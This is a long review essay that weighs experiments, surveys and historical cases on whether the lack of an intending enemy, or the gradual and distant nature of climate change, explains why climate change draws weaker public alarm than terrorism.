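Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, gave 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 other people short stories in which one character deliberately or accidentally hurts another. Both kinds of story covered the same range of injuries. All three groups rated the deliberate harms as more severe on a scale from 1 to 9. After setting the other factors aside, intent accounted for 51% of the remaining variation in these ratings. That is a large effect, although each participant read both kinds of story and could easily notice the contrast.

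Legal experience did not shrink the effect of intent. Judges and attorneys rated deliberate harms about as severe as other participants did, but rated accidental harms as less severe, so the gap was wider among the professionals. Perhaps they were so used to excusing accidents that they carried the habit over to a question about damage. Half the participants read gruesome descriptions of the injuries, which led people outside the law to judge the acts morally worse but had no detectable effect on the moral judgements of judges or attorneys. Since intent still affected the professionals' ratings, this suggests that its effect is more than a reaction to upsetting details.

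Sweetman and McManus ran a test with many more stories in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, a study mainly about disgust. They asked 226 Americans about 70 minor offences that a character committed either deliberately or by accident, such as pulling the emergency brake while leaving a subway car. Participants rated the deliberate acts as more harmful by about one point on a scale from 0 to 6 (*d* = 0.56).

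*The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* found the same tendency when people judged someone who had borrowed from another culture. Average ratings of harm were 4.49 when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 in a control version and 2.32 when the intentions were good. The difference between the bad-intentions and control versions gives a *d* of about 0.76, calculated from the reported standard deviations.

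These studies make it unlikely that harm magnification was a fluke of the two Princeton stories, but they tell us less about its size. Much of the harm in cultural appropriation is the insult, and a deliberate insult really is worse than a clumsy one. Pulling an emergency brake on purpose could also be worse than pulling it by accident. The river experiment avoids this problem because the losses have a correct total. However, it had only 55 participants, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so the 79% error may not be typical.

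### Human and natural causes

Many disasters involve people who meant no harm, such as the crew of a leaking oil tanker. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, ran four experiments and found that the same damage seems worse when humans cause it. For example, people judged the death of the same number of birds from oil more negatively when humans were responsible than when nature was.

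Siegrist and Sütterlin explain this by the affect heuristic, the habit of judging something by the feeling it produces. In their analysis, participants' feelings fully accounted for the difference in how they judged the damage. They also found that people given identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power judged nuclear power more negatively. Both technologies are human-made, so human involvement cannot explain this difference. Some of the dislike of human-caused disasters may likewise be a dislike of particular industries, which then affects how people interpret the numbers.

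In another study, 185 people, most of them American undergraduates, compared ten pairs of dangers. The two dangers in each pair had the same outcome, which the instructions described as equally severe. One pair was a rash from poison ivy or from formaldehyde, and another was death in a heatwave or from a faulty furnace. More people called the artificial version more dangerous in nine of the ten pairs, and worse in seven. They did not consistently think it more likely or more unfair. Of the 185 participants, 97 reliably preferred to suffer the natural version, when about nine would be expected to by chance, and none reliably preferred the artificial one.

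However, more people found lightning scarier than a downed power line, and cancer from faulty genes scarier than cancer from smoking. So artificial causes do not always frighten people more than natural ones, even when most people would prefer the natural one.

The researchers then asked 91 other people how much responsibility and outrage they would assign in each case. Artificial dangers usually produced more of both. But across the ten pairs, the responsibility assigned to the person who caused the harm was only weakly correlated with how strongly people preferred the natural version (0.17, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Ten pairs are too few to rule out a role for blame, but the weak correlation is consistent with the simpler explanation that people think of nature as good and so mind natural harm less.

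### Attackers, animals and hurricanes

The experiments so far fix the damage in advance and ask people to evaluate it. Harrison, Ahn and Adolphs (2015), in *Exploring the Structure of Human Defensive Responses from Judgments of Threat Scenarios*, asked about dangers whose outcome was still open. They wrote 29 scenarios, including a hurricane ten minutes from New York, a bear 50 yards away and a hand grabbing the reader's arm outside an empty building at night. Eighty-five people chose what they would do, and 33 others rated the scenarios. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that the lowest-rated scenario scored 0 and the highest scored 1:

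| Average rating | Natural disasters | Animals | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Immediacy | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ease of escape | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Ambiguity | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

People rated the disasters and animals as more dangerous than the human attackers. This doesn't refute Gilbert, because the scenarios were not matched for damage. A hurricane worse than Sandy would hurt far more people than someone who grabs a person's arm and might turn out to be a friend. The human scenarios were also easier to escape. But the ratings show that people readily recognise a severe danger even when no enemy is behind it, at least when it is close and about to happen.

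The threats differed most clearly in how people said they would respond. They mostly wanted to flee from animals and disasters, but tended to hide, freeze or assess the situation if the danger was already very near. With human attackers, they were also ready to scream, struggle or look for a weapon. Screaming may frighten off an attacker, but it can't stop a hurricane. People may therefore respond to agents with a different kind of alarm, not necessarily a stronger one. This could still affect politics, since an enemy gives people somebody to fight. However, these are imagined reactions, and few people know what they would do if a real danger were that close.

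### Does disgust depend on intent?

Gilbert listed moral offence and an intending agent as separate features, and his examples of strong moral rules were about food and sex. If disgusting acts outrage people even when nobody intended them, a hazard could cause outrage without a hostile agent. But if that outrage depends on intent, the two features partly overlap.

In 2011, the psychologists Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe reported that intent matters less for disgusting acts than for harmful ones. Their participants were fairly forgiving of somebody who accidentally poisoned a cousin with a peanut allergy, but less forgiving of somebody who slept with a long-lost sibling without knowing they were related. Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, repeated one of these experiments with 400 people, five times the original number, and found the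 same pattern.

The replication used only one story of each kind, and incest is stranger than poisoning as well as more disgusting. In this research, people also usually judge the disgusting acts to be less serious than the harmful ones, and many of the disgusting acts, such as drinking one's own urine, affect nobody else. Tom Kupfer and colleagues therefore wrote 14 more closely matched pairs of stories. In one pair, somebody about to leave a crowded lift either presses all the buttons or breaks wind. In 2020 they reported no statistically reliable difference between the harmful and disgusting acts in how much intent mattered.

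Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, conclude from this result and others, including a study in Iran, that intent matters equally for both kinds of act. They point out that feeling disgust is different from condemning someone. Anyone who saw a stabbing would be horrified even if it was an accident, but their opinion of the person holding the knife would depend heavily on whether it was intentional.

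That distinction is sound, but the claim of equality is probably too strong. Sweetman and McManus calculated that a study with 14 stories would have at most a one-in-four chance of detecting a small difference (*d* = 0.2), however many people took part, so they expanded the set to 70. Deliberate acts seemed much more wrong than accidental ones, with a *d* of 1.31 for harmful acts and 1.04 for disgusting ones. The difference of 0.27 was statistically reliable, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.41, and it hardly changed when they adjusted for how strange the acts seemed. They also found a difference in the 2020 data when they used a method better suited to rating scales, although some of their other tests were inconclusive.

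Intent therefore matters about four-fifths as much for disgusting acts as for harmful ones. Most of the outrage people feel at disgusting acts depends on intent, though a little does not. This weakens Gilbert's joke about kittens, because fewer people would protest if the kittens had got into the food by accident.

### From judging damage to fearing it

Ames and Fiske suggest that harm magnification helps to explain why governments spend so much on preventing murder and terrorism compared with global warming and malnutrition. However, their participants judged damage that had already happened, and weren't asked how much they feared a future event or would pay to prevent one. A person who remembers an attack as twice as destructive as it was would plausibly be more afraid of the next one, but none of these experiments tested that. Officials have statistics to correct their impressions, but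 this is less reassuring given that participants in the river experiment magnified the harm even though they had just seen the exact figures.

The findings also fit poorly with Gilbert's picture of a fast, ancient alarm triggered by bad intentions. Kupfer and colleagues review experiments in which people judged a wrongdoer while doing another mental task. The distracted participants still recognised accidents as accidents, but condemned them more harshly than other participants did. Distraction did not change how they judged failed attempts to hurt someone. So people's quick reaction may be to condemn whoever caused the harm, and it may take extra effort to allow for an innocent explanation. This would fit the findings that children of about three often blame people as much for accidents as for deliberate harm, and that an oil spill seems worse than a natural leak even though nobody wanted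 the spill.

How much people care about intent also varies by culture. Kupfer and colleagues cite a study of ten communities in which people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to a wrongdoer's state of mind than people in eight small-scale societies. Most of the experiments on harm magnification used participants from large modern societies, so their results may overstate how much intent matters to people in general.

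Climate change is human-caused but unintended. Siegrist and Sütterlin's results imply that a flood caused by man-made warming should upset people more than the same flood caused by natural weather. Ames and Fiske's imply that it should upset them less than if saboteurs had blown up a dam. If both are right, reactions to climate change should fall between reactions to sabotage and to natural hazards. Gilbert's comparison with terrorism would then hold, but the lack of an enemy could not explain why people would worry less about climate change than about a purely natural danger of the same size. None of these experiments compared all three causes with the damage held constant, so they cannot show whether people react to climate change more as they do to sabotage or to natural hazards.

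Whether people see global warming as intended or accidental harm may depend on who is judging. In studies by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, which Kupfer and colleagues summarise, people called a side effect intentional when it damaged the environment, but not when it helped. People also attribute more intent to members of a rival racial or political group than to their own, even when the facts are identical. Someone who blames warming on oil executives may therefore see it as close to deliberate, but would probably call their own car's exhaust an unfortunate side effect.

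## Experiments on sudden, gradual and distant dangers

Besides his point about intent, Gilbert claimed that the brain's alarm is ancient and responds best to present dangers and sudden changes. If he was right, these features could explain a muted reaction to climate change even if the lack of an enemy made no difference.

### Snakes and guns

If our sense of alarm evolved, the dangers that killed our distant ancestors should trigger it more easily than modern ones. The psychologists Arne Öhman and Susan Mineka developed this idea into the fear module theory, according to which the brain has a dedicated, fast pathway for ancient threats such as snakes. In a 1994 experiment, Öhman and Joaquim Soares flashed pictures of snakes and spiders too briefly for people to recognise them, but people who feared the animals still showed a skin response.

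Štolhoferová and colleagues chose the pictures in their skin-response study to test whether it matters how long humans and their ancestors have faced a danger. Venomous snakes and heights were the ancient dangers, and firearms and airborne diseases were the modern ones. People's skin reacted to snakes about as often as to firearms (20% against 19%), and the difference was not statistically reliable. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modestly higher rate for snakes, but not a difference as large as the one it found for heights.

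Guns and even scenes from an epidemic produced more reactions than leaves did, so ancient dangers are not the only ones that set off the alarm. Ancient dangers may still produce larger reactions. Among the reactions that occurred, those to snakes and heights were reliably larger than those to leaves, while those to guns and diseases were not. But the average reaction to snakes (12.2 kilo-ohms) was close to the average for guns (11.2), and a direct comparison again showed no reliable difference. The two ancient dangers, snakes and heights, differed from each other far more than snakes differed from guns.

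The researchers did find one hint of an automatic response to snakes. People were more likely to react to a picture of a height, a gun or a disease if they later rated it as frightening, but their ratings of individual snakes did not predict their reactions. The researchers suggest that people's bodies respond to snakes partly without conscious judgement. This fits the fear module theory, though the researchers did not test that theory directly.

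Earlier studies had also produced mixed results. Štolhoferová and colleagues cite a systematic review in which Soheil Shapouri and Leonard Martin found no conclusive advantage for either ancient or modern threats. In visual search tasks, people noticed guns and knives as readily as ancient dangers. Anders Flykt, Francisco Esteves and Öhman found that guns could produce an automatic skin response too, if they pointed straight at the viewer. So a modern danger may set off an old reaction if it looks immediate. This supports Gilbert's point about present dangers more than his point about ancient ones.

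The 2026 study has some limits as a comparison of snakes and guns. About four-fifths of the participants were women, half were 23 or younger, and most had probably seen few guns, which are uncommon in the Czech Republic. Some of the guns pointed at the camera, but none of the snakes was about to strike. The disease pictures may also have had a weaker effect because the researchers collected the data towards the end of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people were used to masks.

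### Getting used to unusual weather

Gilbert illustrated gradual change with a refrigerator hum that rises too slowly for anyone to notice. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues looked for a similar effect in how Americans talk about the weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016 and counted how many contained weather words. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with the local average for the same week in the 1980s. Because temperatures had changed a good deal in some places and seasons and hardly at all in others, the researchers could compare people for whom a temperature was new with people who had experienced it for years.

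People posted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in a cold season, or unusually hot in a hot and humid one. But after about five consecutive winters 3°C colder than the old average, they no longer posted more than usual about the cold. The extra posting about unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, and the weather from two to four years earlier counted most.

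A moving baseline like this can hide a large change. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.05°C a year, and people compare each year with the weather five years before. After 80 years the climate is 4°C warmer, but each year seems only 5 × 0.05 = 0.25°C warmer than normal, a difference that ordinary variation can easily hide. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of the baseline to simulations of a century of high emissions. On average, 26% of years would seem cooler than expected.

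To test whether people stopped commenting because the weather no longer bothered them, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped finding the weather remarkable but did not find it any more pleasant. This is closer to Gilbert's example of Los Angeles drivers, who got used to traffic they disliked, than to the refrigerator that nobody heard.

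The study is good evidence that people's sense of normal weather changes quickly, but it did not measure worry. People may still worry about things they have known for years, even if they seldom post about them. Americans' worry about climate change was close to its record high in 2026, which would be odd if people could only worry about weather that surprised them. The results also apply only to average temperatures. Moore and colleagues point out that people may not get used to storms, floods and wildfires in the same way.

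Feeling a danger in the moment affects what people say about the climate. *Do Individual Differences in Perception Affect Awareness of Climate Change?* (Cipriani, Frumento and colleagues, 2024) describes six experiments by Jane Risen and Clayton Critcher. People in warmer surroundings were more likely to believe in global warming, whatever their politics, and thirsty people rated the risk of drought higher.

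However, sudden heat may have little effect on people's beliefs once it has passed. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* uses a survey of 1,605 people about the weather in 2022. Those who had lived through more record-breaking hot days were more likely to say that daytime heat had been worse than in earlier years, but they were not reliably more likely to believe in climate change. One possible reason this differs from Risen and Critcher's result is that their participants were warm or thirsty while they answered, whereas the survey asked about remembered heat.

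### A lake that stops freezing

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested how people react when the same warming looks sudden, which the Twitter study could not show. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, they told more than 700 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a graph showing whether the lake froze in each of those winters. The researchers generated the data so that the trend was equally strong in both.

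People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperature record did. According to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, the average ratings were 7.5 and 6.6 out of 10. Liu and colleagues report an effect size of *d* = 0.40. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, even though they had not seen any temperatures. A second experiment, with 235 people, used records from five real lakes, and the average ratings were 7.8 in the lake group and 6.7 in the temperature group.

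Liu and colleagues think the yes-or-no record creates an illusion of sudden change. The chance of a freeze falls gradually, but each winter the lake either freezes or does not. The graph therefore shows mostly frozen winters followed by mostly unfrozen ones, and people see a break between them. In another experiment with about 400 people, 73% of those who saw the lake record noticed a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on when the change happened. In both groups, people who noticed a break rated the impact of climate change higher.

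This supports Gilbert's claim that sudden change gets more attention, although the effect was moderate. People who saw the gradual curve still rated the impact at 6.6 out of 10, so they were not indifferent to it. The lake record may also have had a stronger effect because it was sadder. Both groups read about the skating, but only the lake graph showed the town losing this tradition. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the project, acknowledges that emotional connection and lower mental effort could have played a part. Testing a yes-or-no record of something nobody would miss could help separate these explanations.

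The experiments measured how large people thought the impact was. They left open whether the lake record would make anyone more worried or more willing to pay for climate policy, and the researchers say future work should look at action. But the results do show that a hazard can be both gradual and sudden. A slow process often crosses thresholds, such as the first winter without skating, and people may react differently depending on whether they look at the trend or the threshold.

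### Does climate change feel distant?

Researchers have studied distant dangers in terms of psychological distance, which is how remote something feels in time, place, social relation or likelihood. The idea comes from construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, which holds that people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. Someone planning a holiday next year might think about rest, while someone leaving tomorrow thinks about packing. Many campaigners concluded that people neglect climate change because it feels far away, and that they would act if it felt closer.

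Polls give little support to the first half of this idea. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed 27 opinion polls from around the world and concluded that most people think climate change is happening now and close by. The psychologist Ben Newell notes in a UNSW article about the review, *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), that almost half of Americans polled in 1997, nine years before Gilbert's essay, thought climate change had already begun.

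But the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) describes a poll in which 82% of European and 76% of American respondents agreed that climate change was having an impact on their everyday lives. In a British poll, only 21% thought it had already affected them significantly. Someone who had noticed warmer winters but had not suffered much from them could easily say yes to the first question and no to the second.

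People also seem to find climate change more distant when researchers let them describe it in their own words. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study in which participants wrote ten statements about climate change, and many described it as very distant. In another study, people discussed and sorted pictures. They associated climate change most strongly with distant, abstract images, although pictures of local events stirred stronger feelings. So people may agree in a poll that climate change is happening here and now, and still picture it as something distant.

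Some of the disagreement comes from badly designed questions. Keller and colleagues point out that surveys often ask whether the effects of climate change will fall mostly nearby or mostly far away. Someone who expects floods both at home and abroad can't answer this accurately, and may appear to see climate change as distant.

### Does making a danger feel closer raise support for action?

*The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, a 2020 review by Maiella, La Malva and colleagues, found that people who saw climate change as closer and more concrete were more inclined to act in environmentally friendly ways, according to a summary in the editorial *Achieving Well-Being*. But the causation could run the other way, because people who already care about climate change may look harder for its effects nearby.

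Later reviewers found that the correlation itself was unreliable. Van Valkengoed and colleagues concluded that people who see climate change as distant do not necessarily do less about it. According to Reynolds, people who expected serious consequences for society but few for themselves tended to support climate policy strongly, especially if they thought developing countries would suffer badly. Their concern was for other people, so it did not depend on the danger being near.

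Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. Keller and colleagues identified 51 that tried to change how distant climate change felt. Making it seem closer increased environmental behaviour and policy support in some studies, reduced them in others and made no difference in others. Some of the messages did not make climate change feel closer. *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* (Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, 2026) reports further experiments in which people's sense of distance again responded inconsistently.

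Most of these experiments gave everyone the same text or video. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead used a writing program with a language model to help people imagine a policy's effects on their own lives. After a participant gives some personal details, the program writes the opening of a story set in that person's life. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes while the program suggests the next few words.

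The researchers tested the program in two experiments. In the first, with 1,007 people, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the second, with 894 people, they wrote about a day when a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written vignette on the same issue, and the other used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the advantage of the personalised stories in standard deviations:

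| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not reliable) | 0.67 |

The stories made both dangers feel closer by nearly the same amount, but attitudes changed much more in the satellite experiment than in the funding experiment, where they moved only slightly. Participants in the satellite experiment became more willing to spend money on satellite security and said they would be more likely to vote against politicians who cut it. Making a danger feel closer can therefore increase support for action, but how much depends on the issue.

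Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose because people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years as the other experiment's topic, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's views on it. Consistent with this, the story raised support 0.32 standard deviations more than the vignette did among people who knew little about science funding, but hardly any more among the rest. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers also changed the questions they used to measure attitudes between the two experiments, because answers in the first had moved so little.

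The satellite story also differed in having a hostile attacker, Gilbert's first feature, but there is little evidence that this explains the result. Its readers ended up only about 0.13 standard deviations more supportive than people who had written about something unrelated (0.67 minus 0.54), so reading about an enemy was not enough to change attitudes much, at least with this vignette. A better test would compare a satellite attack with an identical failure caused by a solar storm.

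The closeness results should also be read with some caution. The funding experiment asked participants whether they could clearly imagine how cuts might affect them personally, just after they had spent six minutes imagining this. The researchers measured everything immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a week. Some participants found the stories hard to believe, and others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they paid less attention to the policy.

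Worry was not a main outcome in either experiment, and research on psychological distance has focused more on beliefs, policy support and behaviour. Some evidence suggests that worry can rise when people experience a danger directly. UNSW reports that the share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, a period that included the Black Summer bushfires. Newell thinks the fires almost certainly contributed, but doubts that describing this as a fall in psychological distance explains anything more. The fires were both near and sudden, so the figures cannot separate the effects of nearness and suddenness.

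Actions that take more effort are harder to change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* describes a test of 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance strengthened beliefs about climate change the most, but only by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Participants were also given a tedious task that would get real trees planted. None of the 11 approaches got people to do more of the task, and several led them to do less.

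Messages about nearby danger have worked better when people could protect themselves. Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, sent emails about wildfire preparation to 12,985 Australian homeowners in areas at risk. When the email named the homeowner's suburb, 0.96% of recipients clicked the link for advice, compared with 0.48% for a general message. The rate doubled, but only from 31 people to 62, and clicking a link takes much less effort than preparing a house. Homeowners who clear their gutters make their own houses safer, whereas the benefit of paying a carbon tax is shared with the whole world. A message about local danger therefore gives people a much stronger reason to prepare their houses than to support climate policy.

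## Public reactions to terrorism, climate change and other hazards

Gilbert's original comparison was about real worry and real budgets, which experiments can only imitate. Polls and history cover both directly, but they are worse than experiments at separating causes, because hazards aren't randomly assigned to countries.

### Sunstein on terrorism and climate change

At about the same time, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein took up Gilbert's puzzle in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007). He compared the Iraq war with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to limit rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States never ratified the treaty. Estimates at the time put the cost of each above $300 billion for the United States alone, and the war cost more than economists had expected the treaty to.

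These figures are weak evidence about public alarm, because voters never chose between the war and the treaty, and the government gave several reasons for invading Iraq. The form of payment also differed, since Americans paid for the war through taxes and borrowing, whereas Kyoto would have raised their fuel and electricity bills.

Sunstein's explanation is that people weigh costs against benefits by intuition. Americans thought that fighting terrorism would make them much safer soon, at a price they could accept. They thought that fighting climate change would cost a lot and do little for them in the near future. Four habits of mind influence these judgements:

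- Availability: people judge how big a danger is by how easily they can think of examples.
- Probability neglect: strong emotions lead people to ignore how unlikely an outcome is.
- Outrage: people want to act against somebody who has done wrong.
- Myopia: people give little weight to harm that is years away.

Outrage and myopia overlap with Gilbert's points about moral offence and present danger. But availability does not depend on an evolved detector of agents. *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (Sunstein, 2005) describes an experiment in which people read about an invented disease said to be spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, and others read about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Everyone then imagined having the disease for three weeks and wrote about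 it. Those who read about the easily imagined symptoms thought they were much more likely to catch the disease, although no enemy was spreading either version. People also rush to buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, and buy less of it as the memory fades.

The differences between countries are a bigger problem for Gilbert. In the early 2000s, European governments were keener than the United States to act on climate change, while France and Germany wanted clearer proof of danger before a war in Iraq. Europeans and Americans presumably inherited the same alarm system, so it cannot explain why they reacted differently. Gilbert could answer that evolution sets a general tendency and that politics and experience explain the variation around it. That may be true, but someone would still have to show how much of the reaction comes from the general tendency.

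Sunstein's theory also does not easily explain Europe's willingness to act on climate change, which he calls the "real puzzle". The harms of warming were not obviously easier to picture in Europe than in the United States. The proposed explanation is that cutting emissions would have been unusually expensive for the United States. Sunstein presents the wider claim, that availability helps explain national differences, as a hypothesis because researchers had too little data on how people in different countries perceive risks.

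Sunstein also predicted that Americans would support major climate measures only if these seemed cheap, or if something like a memorable disaster convinced people that they had much to gain soon. The main American climate law since then, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, met the first condition because it relied on subsidies instead of a carbon tax, which kept its visible cost low. But this was evidently not enough to win over both parties, since the law passed without a single Republican vote and Congress cut back many of the subsidies in 2025.

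### Which risks Americans want the government to reduce

Gilbert and Sunstein each started from two dangers already famous for the contrast between them. Friedman (2018), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, instead studied 100 life-threatening risks, including all 69 that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, as well as possible catastrophes such as nuclear war.

In the survey, 3,000 Americans compared two randomly chosen risks at a time. Depending on the question, they picked the one they thought had killed more Americans in the past year, was more unfair to its victims, or should get more government money to reduce it. Each risk's score was the share of its comparisons in which respondents picked it.

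People's ranking of hazards by the number of Americans they kill matched the actual death tolls fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82. They ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, close to bicycle accidents and tornadoes, but third for government spending. They also ranked it second for unfairness, behind child abuse, and second for the government's responsibility to protect people, behind nuclear war.

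This pattern held for the other risks too. Perceived harm accounted for about a third of the variation in spending priorities. Adding unfairness and government responsibility raised that to 83%. When Friedman asked a smaller group what made a risk unfair, they tended to mention whether somebody had inflicted it deliberately, whether the victims could have avoided it, and whether it caused great suffering. Intent therefore seems to matter as one part of a broader judgement about fairness.

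The two top priorities, however, were cancer and heart disease. Air pollution came sixth and war only 24th. If people were indifferent to dangers without an enemy, they should not have ranked diseases above terrorism. Cancer and heart disease kill huge numbers of people, and almost everyone knows a victim. An enemy may raise a danger far above the rank its death toll would give it, as with terrorism, but may not be necessary for a high rank.

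Friedman's results are correlations, and people may call a risk unfair because they already want the government to fight it. The questions about responsibility and spending are also similar, so it is not surprising that their answers were correlated. But the answers were not identical, since nuclear war ranked first for responsibility and 21st for spending.

Friedman argues that these results count against explanations based on bias, including probability neglect. They do count against the claim that people overestimate how many Americans terrorists kill. But *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) defines the bias as paying too little attention to probability, which people can do even when they know the odds. The survey cannot show whether someone who correctly ranks terrorism 51st for deaths but ranks it third for spending is neglecting probability or making a considered judgement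 about fairness.

### Is the public alarmed about climate change?

Gilbert's premise that nobody seems to care was already doubtful for the United States, and it is even harder to defend internationally. According to Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats*, a median of 69% of people across 25 countries considered terrorism a major threat to their country in early 2025, and 67% said the same of climate change. Of the problems in the survey, false information online ranked highest, at 72%.

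A two-point gap is far too small to fit a theory that people are built to fear terrorists and overlook the climate. The United States is closer to Gilbert's description. Pew Research Center's *Global climate change as a threat* reports that it was one of only three countries, with Israel and Nigeria, where no majority called climate change a major threat. As both Gilbert and Sunstein would have expected, 24% of Israelis called it one about a year and a half after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and terrorism worried them far more than anything else on the list.

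Rankings can change quickly. Time reported that in a 2018 survey by the same pollsters, climate change was the top concern in 13 of 26 countries and the Islamic State group in eight. In the 2025 survey, terrorism was the top concern in four countries, infectious disease in three and climate change in none. The two surveys listed different threats, so the comparison is rough. But climate change was just as impersonal and gradual in 2018 as in 2025, so something else must have moved it down the list, such as inflation, wars or the politics of the issue.

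The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk reported in 2024 that 89% of nearly 130,000 people surveyed in 125 countries also wanted their government to do more about global warming. In the same survey, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight it, though their answers didn't commit them to paying. People are less willing to accept a specific charge. When EPIC asked people in the United States in 2025 about a charge on their energy bills, only 38% would accept even $1 a month.

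Climate change also usually comes near the bottom when American voters rank policy priorities. This does little to support Gilbert, because dangers with an enemy can also rank low despite widespread worry. Friedman notes that about half of Americans regularly tell pollsters they are worried that terrorists will kill someone in their family, yet terrorism usually ranks low when people name the country's most important problems. People can worry about many things, but they name only one or two when a pollster asks what matters most, and these are often the economy or whatever is in the news.

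Alarm about an enemy also fades. In 2001 almost half of Americans strongly agreed that the government must stop terrorism even if it intruded on some people's rights and privacy, according to Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009). By 2003 the figure was 30%. Concern about disease has followed a similar path since the COVID-19 pandemic. Pew Research Center found that in nine rich countries the share who called infectious disease a major threat fell from 74% in 2020 to 61% in 2022 and 50% in 2025. Moncrieff's theory suggests that fear of a hidden enemy should last unusually long, because a quiet period is weak evidence that the threat has gone. These figures don't show fear of terrorism lasting longer than fear of disease, although the survey questions are too different to compare the rates of decline exactly.

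### Fast reactions without an enemy

If an intending agent were necessary for strong alarm, impersonal hazards should rarely bring fast and expensive action. Several have. The table gives a rough judgement of which of Gilbert's features each case had when people first had to react to it:

| Hazard | Intending agent | Moral offence | Present danger | Sudden change | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
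| September 11 attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Mad cow disease | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ozone depletion | No | Little | Partly | Partly | Treaty about two years and four months after scientists reported the ozone hole |
| COVID-19, early 2020 | No | Little | Yes | Yes | Very strong |
| Tobacco | Partly | Yes, once exposed | No | No | Weak for decades |
| Climate change | No | Disputed | Partly | No | High worry, low willingness to pay |

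Mad cow disease is a brain disease of cattle that people can catch from infected beef. When it first appeared in a handful of German cows in 2000, 85% of Germans called it a serious threat to public health, according to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*. The article uses the case to argue that new risks frighten people more than familiar ones. Mad cow disease was the most prominent of the food scares of the 1990s, which killed about a hundred people in Europe. Sunstein cites David Vogel's finding that the scares still changed European attitudes for years, and even made people more suspicious of genetically modified food.

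Nobody infected the cattle to hurt people, so the case shows that people can be alarmed without a hostile agent. It is less useful for showing how they react when there is no moral offence either. People believed that regulators had failed them, which gave them somebody to blame. The danger was also in their food, and Gilbert himself says that every society has moral rules about food.

Ozone depletion is a closer match for climate change. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Diplomats agreed on a framework for cooperation in March 1985. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases, and later amendments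 phased most of them out.

Like warming, ozone depletion was a global, invisible problem that people had caused by accident. It was easier to convey to the public, because the word "hole" made a gradual loss seem sudden, much as the unfrozen lake did in the graph experiments, and the link to skin cancer was easy to understand. But the lower cost of fixing it was probably more important. A few companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes, and customers only had to buy a different spray can, whereas replacing fossil fuels affects nearly every part of the economy.

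Sunstein's emphasis on perceived costs and benefits explains two US Senate votes better than Gilbert's four features do. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 to 0. In 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Neither the lack of an enemy nor partisanship can explain the opposite results, because neither ozone depletion nor climate change had an enemy and both votes were unanimous. However, the senators' votes may have reflected pressure from industry more than the feelings of voters.

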